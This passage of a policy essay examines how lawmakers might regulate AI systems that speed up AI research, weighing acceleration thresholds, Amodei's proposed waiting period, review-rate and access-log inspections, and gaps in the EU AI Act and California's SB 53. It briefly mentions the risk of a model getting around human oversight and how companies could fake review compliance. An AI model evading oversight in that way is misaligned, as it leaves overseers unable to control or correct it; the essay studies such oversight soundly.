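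Only some of these thresholds describe what a model can do. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold depends on what people have already done with the model, and Anthropic's depends on how fast the company is progressing. A company with more chips and better staff might cross Anthropic's threshold when a smaller rival with the same model would not. These tests are therefore partly entity-based.

These proposals are also hard to apply. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two considered plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

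The earlier estimate that Anthropic's pace on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR based it on internal benchmark results, computing and staffing data, and interviews. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. That range is too wide to determine whether a company has passed a threshold of two.

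METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. If the pace has exactly doubled, AI's contribution is a factor of roughly 1.7 to 1.8. A company could therefore reach a threshold of two if all causes of acceleration counted, but fall below it if only AI's contribution did.

METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). By the end of November, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold, and Google DeepMind had just credited self-improvement for the latest advance in its Gemini models (Constantin, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). OpenAI was less definite in July, when it said the acceleration might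 become so high "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

Better tests may not arrive in time to help. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests no longer distinguished between strong models, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

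### From code completion to a team of agents

A function-based trigger would avoid these measurements if a regulator could tell when people had handed AI research over to a machine, but the handover has been gradual. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it while the engineer directed and reviewed the work. Anthropic warns that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity.

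An AI company might use a model to finish a line of code while an engineer types. It might also give an agent a question, such as whether a new training method works better, and have it run 200 small experiments overnight. Or it might let a team of agents decide which questions to investigate, divide up the computing budget and propose the next large training run.

| Use | What people still decide | AI that helps build better AI, read literally | Amodei's wait, if the model is new and much stronger | A rule on large training runs that no person has reviewed |
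|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Nearly everything | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Agent running experiments | The question, and what to do with the answer | Covered | Covered | Covered only if it can start large runs |
| Team choosing directions | The total budget, and perhaps final approval | Covered | Covered | Covered if approval is missing |

A ban that covered the first use would outlaw tools that programmers at AI companies use all day. Casar could exempt these tools by banning only research without human involvement, but then a company could have a manager approve whatever the agents proposed. Lawmakers had the same difficulty with the word "solely" in rules on automated decisions.

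Amodei's wait, by contrast, applies regardless of how much authority the model has. During the waiting period, an engineer could not use the new model even to complete code for its successor, so a regulator need not determine where delegation begins. After 60 or 90 days, however, the wait would allow the company to let the model run the whole research programme. It also would not restrict an older model that had complete control of a laboratory.

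The wait also has gaps. A company that trains its models almost continuously could argue about when training ended, or use an unfinished version in the meantime. Anthropic's voluntary version exempts safety work, but deciding what counts requires judgement, since a tool that finds faults in training runs makes models both safer and more capable. If a company sold the model during the wait, its competitors could use it for their own research unless the law also bound customers.

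### What an inspector could check

Some parts of the research process leave records. A law could require a named person to read a description of what had changed since the last training run above a certain size before approving the next one. This would be a compute threshold, but it would apply to runs a company was about to start with AI help, and the company would know the figure in advance. An inspector could check the approval and how long the person spent on it.

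Another measure is how long agents work without review. Suppose a company's agents made 10,000 changes to its training software last month, and people examined 3,000 of them after a median delay of nine days. If people examined only 1,000 of the next month's 10,000 changes, after a median delay of 30 days, they would have handed more of the work to the agents, whether or not anyone called it recursive self-improvement. A company could improve these numbers by having staff click through changes without checking them, so inspectors would need to occasionally insert faulty changes and see whether reviewers caught them.

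According to *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, wants companies to report to the government how much of the research process they have automated. Reporting is a sensible first requirement because an overly broad definition would do little harm. A waiting period or a ban would need a narrower definition.

Access logs would be the best evidence of compliance with the wait. They record which teams used a model and when, and those facts are easier to establish than whether one model is twice as good as another. Logs could not show what an employee did with an answer copied into a notebook, but large-scale automated research is difficult to run by hand, so it is more likely to appear in them.

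### Work that happens inside companies

None of these records is public. A bank's customer at least knows when the bank refuses a loan, but nobody outside an AI company sees an agent improve a training program. The companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that from public models alone one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails once the internal models are included.

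METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's conclusions. Outside review still has some value without full publication. In May, for example, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

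Amodei wants evaluators to work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. He also wants companies to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. This matters because existing laws were written largely with products in mind.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what Amodei asked for in September, including adversarial testing and incident reports, was already EU law. But the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company that intends to sell a model in the EU must start assessing its risks during development. If the company keeps the model permanently for building other models, these duties probably do not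 apply. The Commission could argue that they do, because under the Act's preamble models with systemic risk should always be subject to its rules, but that argument is not strong against the wording of the definition.

California's SB 53 goes further by requiring a large developer's safety framework to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of this risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These duties apply even if nobody outside the company uses the model. However, the law does not limit how much research a developer may automate or require it to report the amount. Its compute threshold also exempts small internal models, no matter how much of the research they do.

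### Objections and replies

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic for Amodei's proposals. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company shapes regulation to suit itself. Anthropic can afford auditors and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can. A mandatory wait that applied equally to all the leading companies might also preserve their ranking.

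The waiting period, however, is a poor way to keep out small competitors, because it would not apply to them and would give them time to catch up. The charge is more plausible against the licensed testing and the power to block models, especially if Congress later extended them to smaller companies. Congress could reduce the danger by writing the scope into the statute and barring evaluators from taking money from the companies they inspect.

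Others worry that such a rule would cover ordinary research. A hospital that uses an AI agent to improve a model for reading X-rays is using AI to build better AI, and so is a student who asks a chatbot to debug a small neural network. Limiting the rule to companies near the frontier would exempt both, but it would bring back an entity-based or sophistication-based test. That tradeoff seems worthwhile, since an outdated list of leading companies is easier to correct than a ban that covers much of computer science. The exemption would become a problem if a small company found a way to automate AI research with little computing power.

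Olle Häggström makes the opposite complaint in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), that a 14-day wait is far too short. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the effect of such waits using a published model of how AI research might accelerate. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by only 37 days, because researchers kept working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse.

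Suppose the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 2 times as fast. During a 60-day wait, the company does 108 days' worth of unaided work instead of 120. At the new speed, it makes up the missing 12 in six days. If the new model instead raised the speed from 1.5 times to 3 times, the company would lose 90 days' worth of work and need 30 days to make it up. The wait therefore matters most after a large jump in speed, which is some reason to limit it to much stronger models.

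Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might gain a year or two. Four months is much less, but the wait also gives people time to study a model before it influences its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the fear of slowing down alone. A longer wait would add to that fear, and a US law would remove it only among American companies. Amodei estimates that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so a four-month delay could use up a third to two thirds of their lead. He would tighten export controls on China and seek an agreement with its government. The July signers also asked for an international effort, but inspectors would then need to read access logs in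 both Chinese and American laboratories.
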